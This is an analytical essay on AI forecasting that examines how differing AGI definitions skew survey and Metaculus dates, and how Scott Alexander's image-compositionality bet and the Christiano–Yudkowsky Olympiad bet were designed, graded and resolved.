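The reader was right to ask for a definition. Each Metaculus question lists four tests, and the easier list uses things that a typical graduate can do. Halstead's sentence instead requires a machine to be better than humans at all relevant tasks, which is a higher standard applied to a wider range of tasks. If forecasters followed that wording, their date would presumably be later than for the Metaculus questions. If they answered from a general impression of what was meant, their date might be about right, but nobody could say exactly which event it was for. If some did each, the median combines forecasts of different events.

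The error mattered because Halstead used the date to support his view that AI was a more pressing problem than climate change for someone choosing what to work on. He also cited a model by Ajeya Cotra that predicted transformative AI in about 2040, and a survey of researchers on the risk of extinction.

Headlines leave out even more. The 2023 item about "human-like AI by 2026" described the AI as "weak" in its first lines but not in its headline. A table of "AGI timelines" in *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, a 2026 post, lists Metaculus's figure (50 percent by 2033) beside the personal forecasts of Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis and a survey of 2,778 researchers. Although the table looks like a range of opinions about one event, part of the spread comes from different definitions, and a reader can't tell how much.

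### Every task or every occupation

That survey gives the best evidence of how much a definition can change a forecast date. In October 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. They randomly assigned respondents to two groups. They asked one group about "high-level machine intelligence", which is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked the other about "full automation of labor", which is reached when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

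Under both survey wordings, respondents were to consider what would be feasible, not what people would adopt. Both wordings also excluded anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

| | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent chance | 2027 | 2037 | 10 years |
| 50 percent chance | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

An occupation is made up of tasks, or is itself a large task. If machines can do every task, they can do every occupation, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. The researchers put it 69 years later. Because the groups were random, differences between them are very unlikely to explain so large a gap. A gap also appeared in earlier AI Impacts surveys, at 77 years in 2016 and about a century in 2022.

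Grace and colleagues wrote that they did not know the cause, but suggested several possibilities. The two sets of questions differed in more than their definitions. Only the tasks version told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so the occupations group may have allowed for wars and disasters. That group also had to think about particular jobs first, including truck driver, surgeon and AI researcher, which may have made full automation seem further away. Some respondents may have thought of "tasks" as mental and "occupations" as including physical work. Others may have ignored the instruction and predicted when employers would actually replace people.

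The preparatory questions also asked respondents to name an occupation that might be among the last to be automated, which probably drew their attention to the hardest cases. "Every task" includes hard cases too, but a reader may overlook them and imagine a machine that is good at most things. If this explains the gap between the dates, the later date better answers a literal question about everything, and the earlier date is closer to what people usually mean by human-level AI. A follow-up could test this by asking the group with the "tasks" wording to name the last task likely to be automated before they answer the main question.

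These forecasts are now dated. The respondents answered when GPT-4 was the leading model, and their forecasts for the task version had moved from 2060 to 2047 in one year. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76 percent of 475 respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. That result doesn't update the 2023 figures, because the question was about how AGI might be reached rather than when. The size of the gap between the two wordings still matters, because an argument about AI that depends on a difference of ten or twenty years can't safely mix forecasts with different definitions.

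### When a company announces AGI

Some forecasters avoid defining AGI by asking whether a company will announce it. Metaculus asked whether OpenAI would claim that GPT-5 was AGI within 30 days of its release, and it did not. In late October 2025, forecasters gave a 1 percent chance that a major laboratory would claim to have AGI by the end of the year.

These questions are much easier to settle, but they are forecasts about what companies will say. A company that wants investors might announce AGI early, and one that fears regulation might delay. Contracts can also affect announcements. In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, because parts of their deal depended on such a declaration. An announcement verified this way could be better evidence about the technology, but only if the panel published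 the definition it used.

Even a forecasting question about an announcement needs resolution criteria. In September 2026, after the release of GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there." A question about a claim by "a major AI lab" would have to specify whether a chip maker counts, and whether a president's personal opinion is a claim by his company.

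AGI Society notes that neither man gave a definition or a test. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made the same complaint within hours, according to *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the consultancy Forrester. Marcus prefers a list of ten tasks he drew up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, on which success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. Metaculus's question requires every part to be met, so allowing two failures is a useful change because one neglected or badly chosen task can't delay a positive result. Forrester, which accepts Huang's claim, objects that several of the ten tasks look more like tests of superintelligence than of AGI.

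Under Metaculus's rules, OpenAI could have settled the easier question by credibly stating that Astra could meet all four of the original criteria. Brockman spoke about AGI in general and mentioned none of the criteria, so the question stayed open.

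## A bet on whether AI can draw what a sentence describes

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander bet a reader called Vitor $100 that within three years an AI would correctly draw at least three of five odd scenes. Unlike the Metaculus questions about general AI, this bet on a narrower ability reached a result. Alexander won, but people disagreed about what the result meant, and it is less clear how much it showed about the ability he and Vitor had been arguing over.

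### Horses and astronauts

That ability is compositionality, which means working out the meaning of a whole from its parts and how they fit together. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same words, so a reader who ignored their order could not tell who bit whom. People can understand sentences they have never met in this way. In *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley's Sharpest Minds?*, Marcus (2022) calls compositionality "the touchstone for AI". Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn had criticised neural networks on similar grounds in the 1980s.

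A scene that reverses the usual arrangement is a good test for an image generator. In 2022 Google's Imagen could draw an astronaut riding a horse, but all four attempts Marcus printed at a horse riding an astronaut were wrong. Imagen 4 failed four more times in June 2025, according to Marcus in *Image generation*. A system trained on many pictures of riders can draw the first scene by reproducing a familiar pattern, but it has to use the structure of the sentence to draw the second. Marcus therefore treats such prompts as a test of understanding.

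### The terms

In 2022 Alexander tried to design stained-glass windows with OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, but it often drew the right objects in the wrong relation to each other. He guessed that "a slightly better language model" would fix most of these errors, and he expected them to disappear after a few months of research. Vitor thought that DALL-E 2 failed because it had no internal model of the world. Truly solving the problem seemed to him "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building general AI, and he offered to bet.

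Alexander, in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, reprints the terms. On 1 June 2025 he would choose the best image model then available and give it five prompts:

1. Stained glass: a woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth.
2. Oil painting: a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat.
3. Digital art: a child crossing a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail.
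4. 3D render: an astronaut in space, holding a fox that wears lipstick.
5. Pixel art: a farmer in a cathedral, holding a red basketball.

The model would draw ten images for each prompt. Alexander would win if at least three prompts each produced an image that was "correct in every particular". If he and Vitor disagreed, Gwern Branwen, the blogger who had tried the octopus prompts on GPT-3, would decide. Branwen had argued publicly that larger models would overcome many such failures, so he was not neutral in the wider dispute, but both sides had agreed to him in advance.

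These are good resolution criteria, with a date, a judge and the exact prompts. But they don't test Vitor's reason for doubting that AI would succeed, since an AI could meet them without anyone learning whether it had an internal model of the world.

### A victory after three months

In September 2022, Alexander announced in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that Imagen had drawn the cat, the llama and the basketball correctly. A Google employee ran the prompts for him, with robots in place of people because Imagen would not draw people. Another Google model, PARTI, got two prompts right, while DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion got none. Alexander accepted a robot in a little hat as "sort of an attempt at a robot farmer", because the original prompt had not asked for a robot.

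Alexander had a stake in the outcome, and he had also chosen the model, changed the prompts, graded the pictures and announced the result. Even an honest grader can see what he hopes to see. If he knows that a llama should have a bell on its tail, he can mistake a round object near the tail for a bell.

Many readers disagreed with Alexander's grading, so Surge AI, a company that employs people to label data and evaluate AI, asked ten of its labelers to judge each picture. Nine accepted the best cat. They split five to five on the best llama, because some thought the object was a globe or doubted it was attached to the animal. None thought any of the robots looked like a farmer, and most of the basketballs looked orange. Surge AI concluded that only the cat clearly passed, and Alexander retracted his claim.

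Surge AI also showed labelers the pictures without the prompts and asked them to guess what the prompts had been. Nobody mentioned lipstick, and those who noticed the llama's bell said it was around the neck or on the snout. Hiding the prompts is a good way to remove the grader's expectations, but this test is too strict to use alone because people leave out many things when they describe a picture. Nobody mentioned that the robot was looking at the cat, although most graders accepted the cat pictures.

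The cat prompt, "a man in a factory looking at a cat wearing a top hat", was ambiguous because the man could be the one wearing the hat. Some labelers noticed this when they compared Imagen with DALL-E 2, and their preference depended on who they thought should wear it. An image with the hat on the man could therefore match the prompt and still fail.

### From DALL-E 3 to ChatGPT 4o

Chen (2024), in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*, repeated the test for Surge AI with five labelers. This time the labelers agreed that the cat should wear the hat, and they accepted nine of DALL-E 3's ten cat pictures and two of its ten farmer pictures. DALL-E 3 failed the other three prompts, and Midjourney failed all five. Two of DALL-E 3's astronaut pictures came close. In one, people who had not seen the prompt described the fox as floating near the astronaut, so he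 was not clearly holding it. In the other, one person took the supposed lipstick for a cherry and another took it for a tongue.

Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) had given a 90 percent chance that a model would satisfy Chen by the end of 2023. Forecasters may have misjudged how strict Chen would be, how much the models would improve, or both.

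In December 2024 Alexander gave Imagen 3 a score of three out of five. A reader tested the model in *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with imagen 3* and found the results "fairly convincing", but worried that Chen might not think the ball was red enough. Alexander couldn't reach Chen for a ruling, so he let the bet run to its deadline.

On 1 June 2025 ChatGPT 4o drew all five scenes correctly, each on the first try. Branwen agreed that Alexander had won. He was willing to call the ball red because the whole picture had a yellow tint, which makes a red object look more orange.

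| Scene | Imagen, 2022, graded by Alexander | Same images, graded by Surge AI | DALL-E 3, January 2024, graded by Surge AI | Imagen 3, December 2024, graded by Alexander | ChatGPT 4o, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raven with key | No | No | 0 of 10 images | No | Yes |
| Cat in top hat | Yes | Yes | 9 of 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Bell on llama's tail | Yes | Evenly split | 0 of 10 | Yes | Yes |
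| Fox in lipstick | No | No | 0 of 10 | No | Yes |
| Farmer with red ball | Yes | No | 2 of 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Prompts passed | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Some readers of Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, still saw an ordinary orange basketball, and one objected that the lead strips in the stained glass did not join up. Even if a strict grader rejected both pictures, Alexander would win with the remaining three.

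Vitor conceded there, but pointed out that he would have won with a two-year deadline. He also complained that Alexander had published the first victory claim without asking him, and said he had never agreed to the robots. Alexander apologised for both in *Open Thread 390*. A bettor who wants to change the terms or announce a result should get the other side's agreement first.

Alexander's informal forecasts did worse than his bet. One was that the problems would disappear within a few months, and they did not. In 2022, *My Bet* also suggested, half jokingly, that within a year or two OpenAI would release a DALL-E 3 that was much bigger, otherwise much the same, and able to solve them all. DALL-E 3 came out in 2023 and passed only two prompts. Readers believed that 4o generated images in a different way, so its success does not show that size alone was enough.

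### One success in ten tries

The bet required only one good image out of ten. If a model draws a share *p* of its images correctly and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one correct image in ten is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>10</sup>. The next table assumes that all five prompts are equally hard.

| Share of images correct | At least one correct in ten | Wins the bet | First image correct for all five prompts |
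|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 32% | Below 0.1% |
| 10% | 65% | 77% | Below 0.1% |
| 20% | 89% | 99% | Below 0.1% |
| 50% | 99.9% | Almost 100% | 3% |
| 90% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 59% |

A model that gets nine pictures in ten wrong would probably win, because it needs only three correct images out of 50, as long as they are for different prompts. DALL-E 3 produced eleven correct images and lost, because nine were for the cat prompt. Marcus complained in 2022 that no schoolchild gets ten tries at every exam question. His objection is fair if the question is whether people can rely on a model, but matters less if it is whether the model can draw such a scene at all. Vitor's claim that a real solution would be AI-complete touched on both questions.

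Marcus also objected that Alexander had tried several models and reported the best. If four models each draw one image in 20 correctly, each has a 32 percent chance of passing, but the chance that at least one passes is about 79 percent. The bet allowed Alexander to choose the best model, but doing so made a bare pass weaker evidence of progress.

The result for 4o is much stronger than the terms required, because all five of its first images were correct. A model that was right half the time would manage this only 3 percent of the time. But the result is still compatible with any success rate above about 55 percent, if we exclude rates that would produce such a run less than one time in 20. So 4o could probably draw scenes like these more often than not, but five images are too few to tell whether it would fail on one in three or one in a hundred.

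Marcus compared Alexander's test to flipping a penny five times, where five heads come up one time in 32. The comparison exaggerates the role of luck, because an image model is much less likely to put lipstick on a fox by chance than a penny is to land heads. The bigger problem is that one person wrote all five prompts and they resemble each other. DALL-E 2 had also failed all five, so the test could detect improvement but not decline. Marcus and his colleague Ernest Davis had made a similar point about language models in 2022. In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus reports Davis's observation that Alexander had retested only the questions an older model got wrong, so he "couldn't detect backsliding".

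### Did Alexander win the argument?

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepts that Alexander won the bet but accuses him of a "motte and bailey", switching from the modest claim that AI can draw these scenes to the bolder claim that it has mastered compositionality. Debaters make the same kind of switch over Omohundro's drives.

The charge is partly fair. Alexander begins his 2025 post by saying he had bet that AI would "master image compositionality", but the terms covered only five prompts. He had been more careful in 2022, when he wrote that he did not want to claim Imagen had fully mastered it. In 2025 he also used the win to support his view that real understanding is just matching deeper patterns. The bet could not test that view, just as correct answers could not settle the dispute over the Chinese room.

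Marcus gave 4o a new prompt asking for five characters on a stage, including a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. 4o failed four times in a row. He suggested that 4o did well on the bet's prompts partly because they had been public for years and might have entered its training data.

But Marcus also reported that 4o correctly drew a new scene of a scientist in a nightclub with a blue frisbee and a red basketball. Alexander answered that it was easy to show 4o succeeding on other prompts of about the same difficulty. One reader who had worried about contamination proposed a deep-sea diver holding a rabbit wearing eyeshadow, and found the resulting picture convincing. Marcus's stage scene was new, but it was also much more complicated than the bet's prompts, so 4o's failure to draw it does not show that novelty was the problem. Contamination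 may have helped a little, but it probably doesn't explain the win.

Alexander said he had already addressed Marcus's other objections. His victory post includes a prompt that 4o failed, in which a fox wearing lipstick holds a basketball and reads a newspaper while a raven with a key sits on its shoulder. He compared the failure to a person trying to remember long instructions after hearing them once, and expected AI to overcome it by planning the picture and drawing it in stages. He thus acknowledges the limits of the win, but his explanation of the failure is a guess, and the bet provides no evidence for it.

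The same error rate could produce both the successes and the failures. Suppose a model gets each detail right 95 percent of the time, independently of the others. It will draw a scene with four details correctly 81 percent of the time, but one with 20 details only 36 percent of the time. Alexander could then find many successes with simple scenes and Marcus many failures with detailed ones, and each sample could be representative of scenes of that length. They would still disagree about how many details a model must handle before it has "mastered" anything.

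Marcus also complained that Alexander, who is known for steelmanning, had picked a weak version of the opposing argument and a little-known opponent. Alexander had a good reason to bet with Vitor, because Vitor had made a specific claim and offered to bet money on it, while Marcus thought the bet was stupid and stayed out. Alexander had also written in 2022 that improvements in AI did not prove Marcus wrong. But Alexander's 2025 post presented Vitor as an example of people who call AI a "stochastic parrot", a view Vitor says he does not hold, and criticised Marcus by name. Since Alexander applied the result to that wider group, he should have answered their best argument.

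### What a fairer test would contain

Marcus recommended a test called Winoground, which asks a model to match two pictures with two captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". In 2022 people matched about 90 percent correctly, while none of the models did much better than chance. The model doesn't have to draw anything, so the test separates understanding the sentence from skill at drawing.

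The same idea would work for image generators. One prompt could ask for an astronaut holding a fox that wears lipstick, and another for an astronaut in lipstick holding a fox. A model that always puts lipstick on the person would get the second prompt right by default, so a model should get credit only if it draws both correctly.

The testers should write new prompts after the model's release, keep them secret until the test, and remove any that people interpret in two ways. A computer could choose the objects and relations at random from a long list, so that neither side could pick favourable examples. Graders would answer a separate question about each detail without knowing which model drew the picture or who had bet on it. The score should count only the first image for each prompt, and some people should draw the same scenes for comparison. With 200 prompts and a 90 percent success rate,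 the margin of error would be about four percentage points.

Researchers already work at this scale. *CCG Diffusion* (2026) makes ten images for each test prompt in T2I-CompBench++, a benchmark with 300 test prompts in each of eight categories, such as colour, number and position.

### Image models in 2026

GenEval, an older test, uses prompts for simple scenes with a few objects. The best scores rose from 0.61 in 2023 to about 0.90 in 2026. *Nucleus-Image* (2026) reports that GPT Image 1, the OpenAI image generator behind ChatGPT 4o, scored 0.84 overall but only 0.61 on giving each object its own attributes.

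Those scores are probably too low, because GenEval's automatic grader is out of date. *EPIC* (2026) had GPT-5.5 check 227 pictures that the grader had rejected, and it judged 190 of them correct. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem benchmark drift and offers a replacement test of 800 prompts with three to ten elements each. *CAST* (2026) reports that two open models, FLUX.2-dev and Qwen-Image-2512, got near-perfect scores on only 19 percent and 12 percent of these prompts, respectively.

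Longer prompts are harder, as expected from the arithmetic. In *SANEval* (2026), GPT Image 1's score for giving objects the right shape falls from 0.41 with one object to 0.10 with more than ten. Its score for colour falls less, from 0.62 to 0.45.

In *GenOlympiad*, Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026) looked for tasks the best models still can't do. Their 801 prompts include 23 dice that add up to 131 and a compass needle that points at the setting sun. A picture passes only if it meets every difficult requirement. Google's Nano Banana Pro passed 23.9 percent, the most of any image model. OpenAI's image models improved from 5.2 percent for GPT Image 1 to 14.9 percent for GPT-Image-2.5. Hu and colleagues chose very hard prompts, and some test chemistry or world knowledge more than compositionality, so these figures don't show how often the models fail in ordinary use.

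When the language model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts first, GPT-Image-2.5's score rose from 14.9 to 33.0 percent. The gain was largest where Sol could work out the answer in words, such as which numbers the dice should show. In *Horse rides astronaut* (2022), Marcus separated the question of whether a skilled user could coax a picture out of Imagen from the question of whether Imagen understood language. Another AI can now do some of the coaxing, so a new bet would have to specify whether the two models count as one system.

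GPT-6 Astra did even better, at 40.5 percent, by writing a program that draws the picture, although its pictures were less attractive than those of the best image models. The result fits Alexander's expectation that planning would help.

Marcus has predicted that clear failures of compositionality will still be easy to find at the end of 2027 because of inherent limits of language models. The 2026 results suggest that he may be right about the failures, but they don't test his explanation. "Easy to find" also needs a definition. Marcus said that in 2025 he found half a dozen failures in less than an hour. That could serve as the standard if he and Alexander agreed on who would search, which systems would count and who would grade the pictures.

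## A disagreement about the speed of progress, reduced to a mathematics contest

Alexander and Vitor disagreed about pictures, so they could bet on them directly. In 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers who study the dangers of AI, had more trouble finding a bet because they disagreed about how the whole world would change. Christiano expected AI's effects to build up over several years, while Yudkowsky expected them to arrive suddenly. They looked for something to bet on that would happen soon and chose a mathematics contest for teenagers.

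### Gradual or sudden

Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces the argument back to 2008, when Yudkowsky debated Robin Hanson, who thought AI would transform the world gradually, as farming and industry had. Christiano expects much faster change than Hanson did, but without a sudden jump. He reasons that before anybody builds an extremely powerful AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one that is still enormously useful. Investors will notice and spend so much on the field that nobody can get far ahead with one cheap new idea. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), the transcript of an online debate that September, Christiano imagined AI doubling the speed of AI research, doubling it again six months later, and again three months after that.

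Yudkowsky argued that an AI only slightly worse than another could be much less useful. Chimpanzees, he said, have at least 95 percent of the human brain's machinery but far less than 10 percent of our effect on the world. He also compared self-improving AI to a nuclear chain reaction, whose growth depends on how many new fissions each fission causes. After 10,000 rounds, a reaction averaging 0.999 new fissions per fission shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its original size, while one averaging 1.001 grows about 22,000-fold.

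He also doubted that weaker AI would change the economy much, because he thought regulators would keep it out of housing, medicine and transport. He expected the world economy to grow at about its usual rate until a powerful AI killed everyone.

### A four-year doubling before a one-year doubling

In this debate, "takeoff" means the period in which AI goes from having little influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. AI Impacts notes that the criteria for a takeoff are generally ambiguous, and quotes Christiano's attempt to make them precise. He counts a takeoff as slow if there is "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" before the first one-year interval in which it doubles.

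Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, since 1.19<sup>4</sup> is roughly 2. World output normally grows by 3 or 4 percent a year, so it takes about 20 years to double. If it grew by 19 percent a year from 2030 to 2034 and then doubled in 2035, the takeoff would be slow by Christiano's definition. The takeoff would be fast if output grew by only 4 percent a year until the same doubling in 2035.

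The philosopher Nick Bostrom used "slow takeoff" for one that lasts decades or centuries, but Christiano's version could be over within a few years. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that readers will think the term means AI is far away, and suggests "smooth" and "sharp" instead. Christiano, however, had written that slow takeoff means AI affects the world sooner. Yudkowsky objected that this was true only relative to the arrival of superintelligence, not relative to the present day.

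### A bet that pays too late

Christiano's definition specifies a quantity, two lengths of time and an order, so it is testable in principle. But Christiano could win a bet on it after any four-year doubling, whereas for Yudkowsky, as Christiano put it, "you don't get to win until doom". Yudkowsky could win only if a one-year doubling came first, and he expected nobody to survive that.

Suppose each man stakes $1,000 and Yudkowsky is 90 percent sure he is right. He has a 10 percent chance of losing $1,000 and a 90 percent chance of winning money he will never spend, so he should refuse the bet despite his confidence. Christiano could instead have paid him in advance and been repaid with interest if the world survived. That works for money, but they mostly wanted public credit for good predictions, which nobody can award before the event.

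They therefore looked for earlier signs, but their views about the next few years were hard to tell apart because both expected existing trends to continue for a while. Christiano proposed OpenAI's programming model Codex as a test case. He thought it would earn less than $10 million a year at first and then roughly double its revenue every year. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if it took a massive leap in two. A forecast that spreads its probability so widely is difficult to bet against. Christiano complained that unless Yudkowsky said in advance what he expected, he could not fairly say later that events had surprised people like Christiano.

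Economic growth, the subject of a separate bet in 2026, had the same fault as the original definition. Christiano thought there would very likely be a year of 10 percent growth before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky agreed that such a year would seem to support Christiano's view, but going without one would not show that Yudkowsky was right until the end.

### From world output to the Olympiad

In the comments under the transcript that November, Christiano offered to bet Yudkowsky on any question he chose in AI, science or technology. Yudkowsky named several events that he thought fitted Christiano's view better than his own, including ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year and somebody spending $10 trillion to train one model. Christiano didn't expect those either, so Yudkowsky had partly been arguing against a view that Christiano didn't hold.

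Yudkowsky's and Christiano's predictions differed clearly when they discussed programs that prove theorems. Yudkowsky suspected that the field needed one key trick, and said he "would not be surprised at all" if an AI won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. Christiano, who had been at the Olympiad in 2008, put the chance at about 1 percent.

The Olympiad is the leading mathematics contest for school students. Contestants have four and a half hours on each of two days to solve three problems a day, writing full proofs. Each problem is worth 7 points, for a total of 42, and the score needed for gold varies by year.

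Christiano quickly raised his figure to 2 percent, and then gave a little under 4 percent by the end of 2025. Another commenter mentioned that forecasters on Metaculus gave about 8 percent, and Yudkowsky answered that his own probability was "at least 16%". Christiano then saw from past Olympiad papers that solving four of the six problems had been enough for gold in some years. He settled on 8 percent for a gold medal at any Olympiad from 2022 to 2025, and 4 percent for solving the hardest problem at one of them. Yudkowsky gave no figure for the hardest problem.

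Christiano wrote all this down in February 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Neither man staked money. Yudkowsky's forecast was "at least" 16 percent, which would have let him claim afterwards that he had been more confident. Christiano invited him to state a higher number if he wanted more credit for winning, and otherwise treated the forecast as exactly 16 percent.

### Choosing the hardest problem

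Christiano would have preferred to pick the hardest problem after seeing the exam, but thought it better to commit to a rule. His rule is normally to use problem 6, the last on the second day. The rule is to use problem 3, the last on the first day, if problem 6 is geometry, or if problem 3 is combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging things) and problem 6 is algebra. He made these exceptions because programs could already solve much geometry and some algebra mechanically, while combinatorics tends to need a new idea each time.

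One commenter objected that the committee chooses problems that are hard for teenagers, not for machines. Problem 3 in 2005 was an inequality that a suitable program could have proved in one line. The committee might also set a problem that is close to a theorem already in a computer's library. The commenter thought an AI was more likely to solve the "hardest" problem than to win gold.

Christiano largely accepted this. He guessed a 10 percent chance that one of the four papers would have such an inequality in the hardest slot, and a 50 percent chance that a serious attempt would solve it. That alone comes to 5 percent, more than the 4 percent he had given for solving the hardest problem by any route. He suggested instead that somebody who didn't yet know the results pick the problem that looked hardest for a machine, but he kept the rule.

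A former medallist who had helped judge a similar contest had the opposite worry, that gold was too easy. He pointed out that on the 2015 paper a specialised program might score 35 points even if it was nowhere near able to solve problem 6.

In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved problem 6 but not problem 3. Because problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, the rule's exceptions made problem 3 the one that counted. AlphaProof had also taken far longer than the contest allows.

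### What one bit is worth

Christiano measured the credit in bits. The number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability one forecaster gave to what happened divided by the probability the other gave. One bit doubles an observer's odds in favour of the forecaster who gave the higher probability.

| Outcome | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Calculation | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
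| Gold | 16% | 8% | log<sub>2</sub>(0.16 / 0.08) | 1 bit to Yudkowsky |
| No gold | 84% | 92% | log<sub>2</sub>(0.92 / 0.84) | About 0.13 bits to Christiano |

An observer who initially trusted both men equally would move to odds of 2:1 for Yudkowsky after a gold, but only to about 1.1:1 for Christiano without one. This is fair to Christiano because both men thought gold unlikely, so its absence would surprise neither of them. He would need about eight such successes to shift the odds as far as Yudkowsky could with one. If Yudkowsky had said 32 percent, a gold would have shifted the odds 2 bits in his favor, and its absence would have shifted them 0.44 bits toward Christiano.

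Christiano and Yudkowsky could also expect to learn little from this bet. If 16 percent was the right probability, Yudkowsky's expected gain was 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13, or about 0.05 bits. It would have taken about twenty independent bets like this one to bring the expected gain to one bit. Christiano wrote that more bets would be better, but they had found only this one.

### Five problems out of six

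On 19 July 2025, three days after the second exam, OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems. Google announced the same score two days later. Each scored 35 points, exactly enough for gold, and neither solved problem 6. Problem 6 was combinatorics and problem 3 was number theory, so Christiano's rule selected problem 6. Yudkowsky won on the gold medal, and the event Christiano gave a 4 percent chance did not happen.

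*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) calls the bet's result not very clear cut, because Christiano had mostly doubted that AI could solve the hardest problem. He was more confident about that, but he also gave a separate probability for gold, and the credit depended on that probability. Yudkowsky gave no probability for the hardest problem, so Christiano's correct prediction about it did not count in the comparison between them.

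People also questioned the test conditions. The Olympiad's own graders marked Google's proofs, while OpenAI had three former medallists mark its answers. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes an OpenAI researcher as saying the model worked in two 4.5-hour sessions, without tools or the internet. The mathematician Terence Tao warned that small changes in format could let a student who would struggle to win bronze win gold. For example, a team leader might rewrite the questions, give hints, submit only the best of six students' answers, or quietly withdraw if all six failed. Tao declined to comment on any result whose method the developers had not disclosed beforehand.

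Christiano had anticipated many of these problems. Before the contest he posted detailed terms under Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market on the bet:

- The developers must have written the software, built the computers and chosen the settings before the contest.
- The system has four and a half hours for each day's problems. It may draft many proofs, but it must choose one to submit.
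- Partly correct answers earn nothing.
- A company may not make a hundred full attempts and report the best, but a hundred companies may each make one.
- Christiano would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible, and would give it the benefit of the doubt about late adjustments if it made its attempt within a week.

By the companies' accounts, both systems met these terms. Five complete proofs are worth 35 points without any partial credit. Google gave its model general hints about Olympiad problems and a collection of good solutions to study, but the terms don't forbid that. If a company failed and kept quiet, that would distort a comparison between companies, as Tao feared, but it would not change whether some AI could win gold. Outsiders still had to trust the companies about time limits and human help, because grading a proof does not show how a machine produced it.

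A publication requirement could also have reversed the result. The bet borrowed its rules from the IMO Grand Challenge, a public challenge to build an AI that wins gold, and those rules required developers to publish the system before the first day. Yudkowsky called this a "foolish little real-world obstacle" and forecast only that the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025. Christiano didn't care about publication either. Neither company had released its system, and a similar Manifold market, *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025), resolved as "no" on 29 July.

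The deadline "by the end of 2025" was ambiguous. Christiano took it to mean a system built before the July contest, and said he would have given a probability of about 10 percent if later systems could attempt the same problems until December. The July results made the difference irrelevant.

The main market was to resolve "yes" if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. A commenter under Christiano's post reported that it did so "with Paul confirming". Yudkowsky had written on Manifold that he expected the two of them to work out how the bet had settled from their own viewpoints, and that he hoped they would write it up. They don't appear to have published a joint account.

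According to Planned Obsolescence, several AI systems scored a perfect 42 at the July 2026 Olympiad in Shanghai, which required solving the hardest problem. Christiano had given AI a 4 percent chance of solving the hardest problem by the 2025 contest, so this result came one contest too late to count against his forecast.

### What the medal says about takeoff

Christiano had also stated in 2022 how a gold medal would change his forecasts. He would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 percent to perhaps 40, and his probability of a hard (sudden) takeoff from 30 percent to perhaps 50. Writing this down stopped him from deciding after a loss that the contest had never mattered.

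It also lets a reader check whether his numbers are consistent. Moving from 30 to 50 percent requires a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. Combined with his 8 percent for gold, this implies he gave gold about a 13 percent chance if a hard takeoff was coming and 6 percent if it was not. A failure to win gold should then have lowered his 30 percent to about 28. These figures are plausible for someone who thinks the contest is weak evidence about takeoff.

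He had also written that if AI won gold in only some of the years and never solved the hardest problem, which is what happened, his update would be "somewhat more limited but in the same direction". By that rule, the 2025 result should have left him between 30 and 50 percent.

Christiano thought a surprising result would be weak evidence about fields where everybody is already spending heavily, because few people had invested in theorem proving. His case for gradual change was mainly about those heavily funded fields. There was also almost no earlier trend in theorem proving for the result to break.

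One commenter thought a full bit was "far too strong", since neither man had put much effort into the question. He would have multiplied Yudkowsky's odds by about 1.05 after a gold, which is 0.07 bits. Christiano largely agreed, saying that each forecast reflected a few hours of thought and that either man could have a good theory of AI but a poor feel for Olympiad problems. He moved his remark about doubling Yudkowsky's weight into a footnote and added that it would be reasonable not to update much.

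Before the 2025 contest, Christiano gave two more reasons for caution. He thought he had overestimated the difficulty of tasks in a subject he knew well, and Yudkowsky had chosen the forecast of his that Yudkowsky disagreed with most. When two people compare a hundred opinions and bet on the one where they differ most, the gap often comes from a careless guess rather than a deep disagreement. But Christiano did not blame everything on this, and also said that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected.

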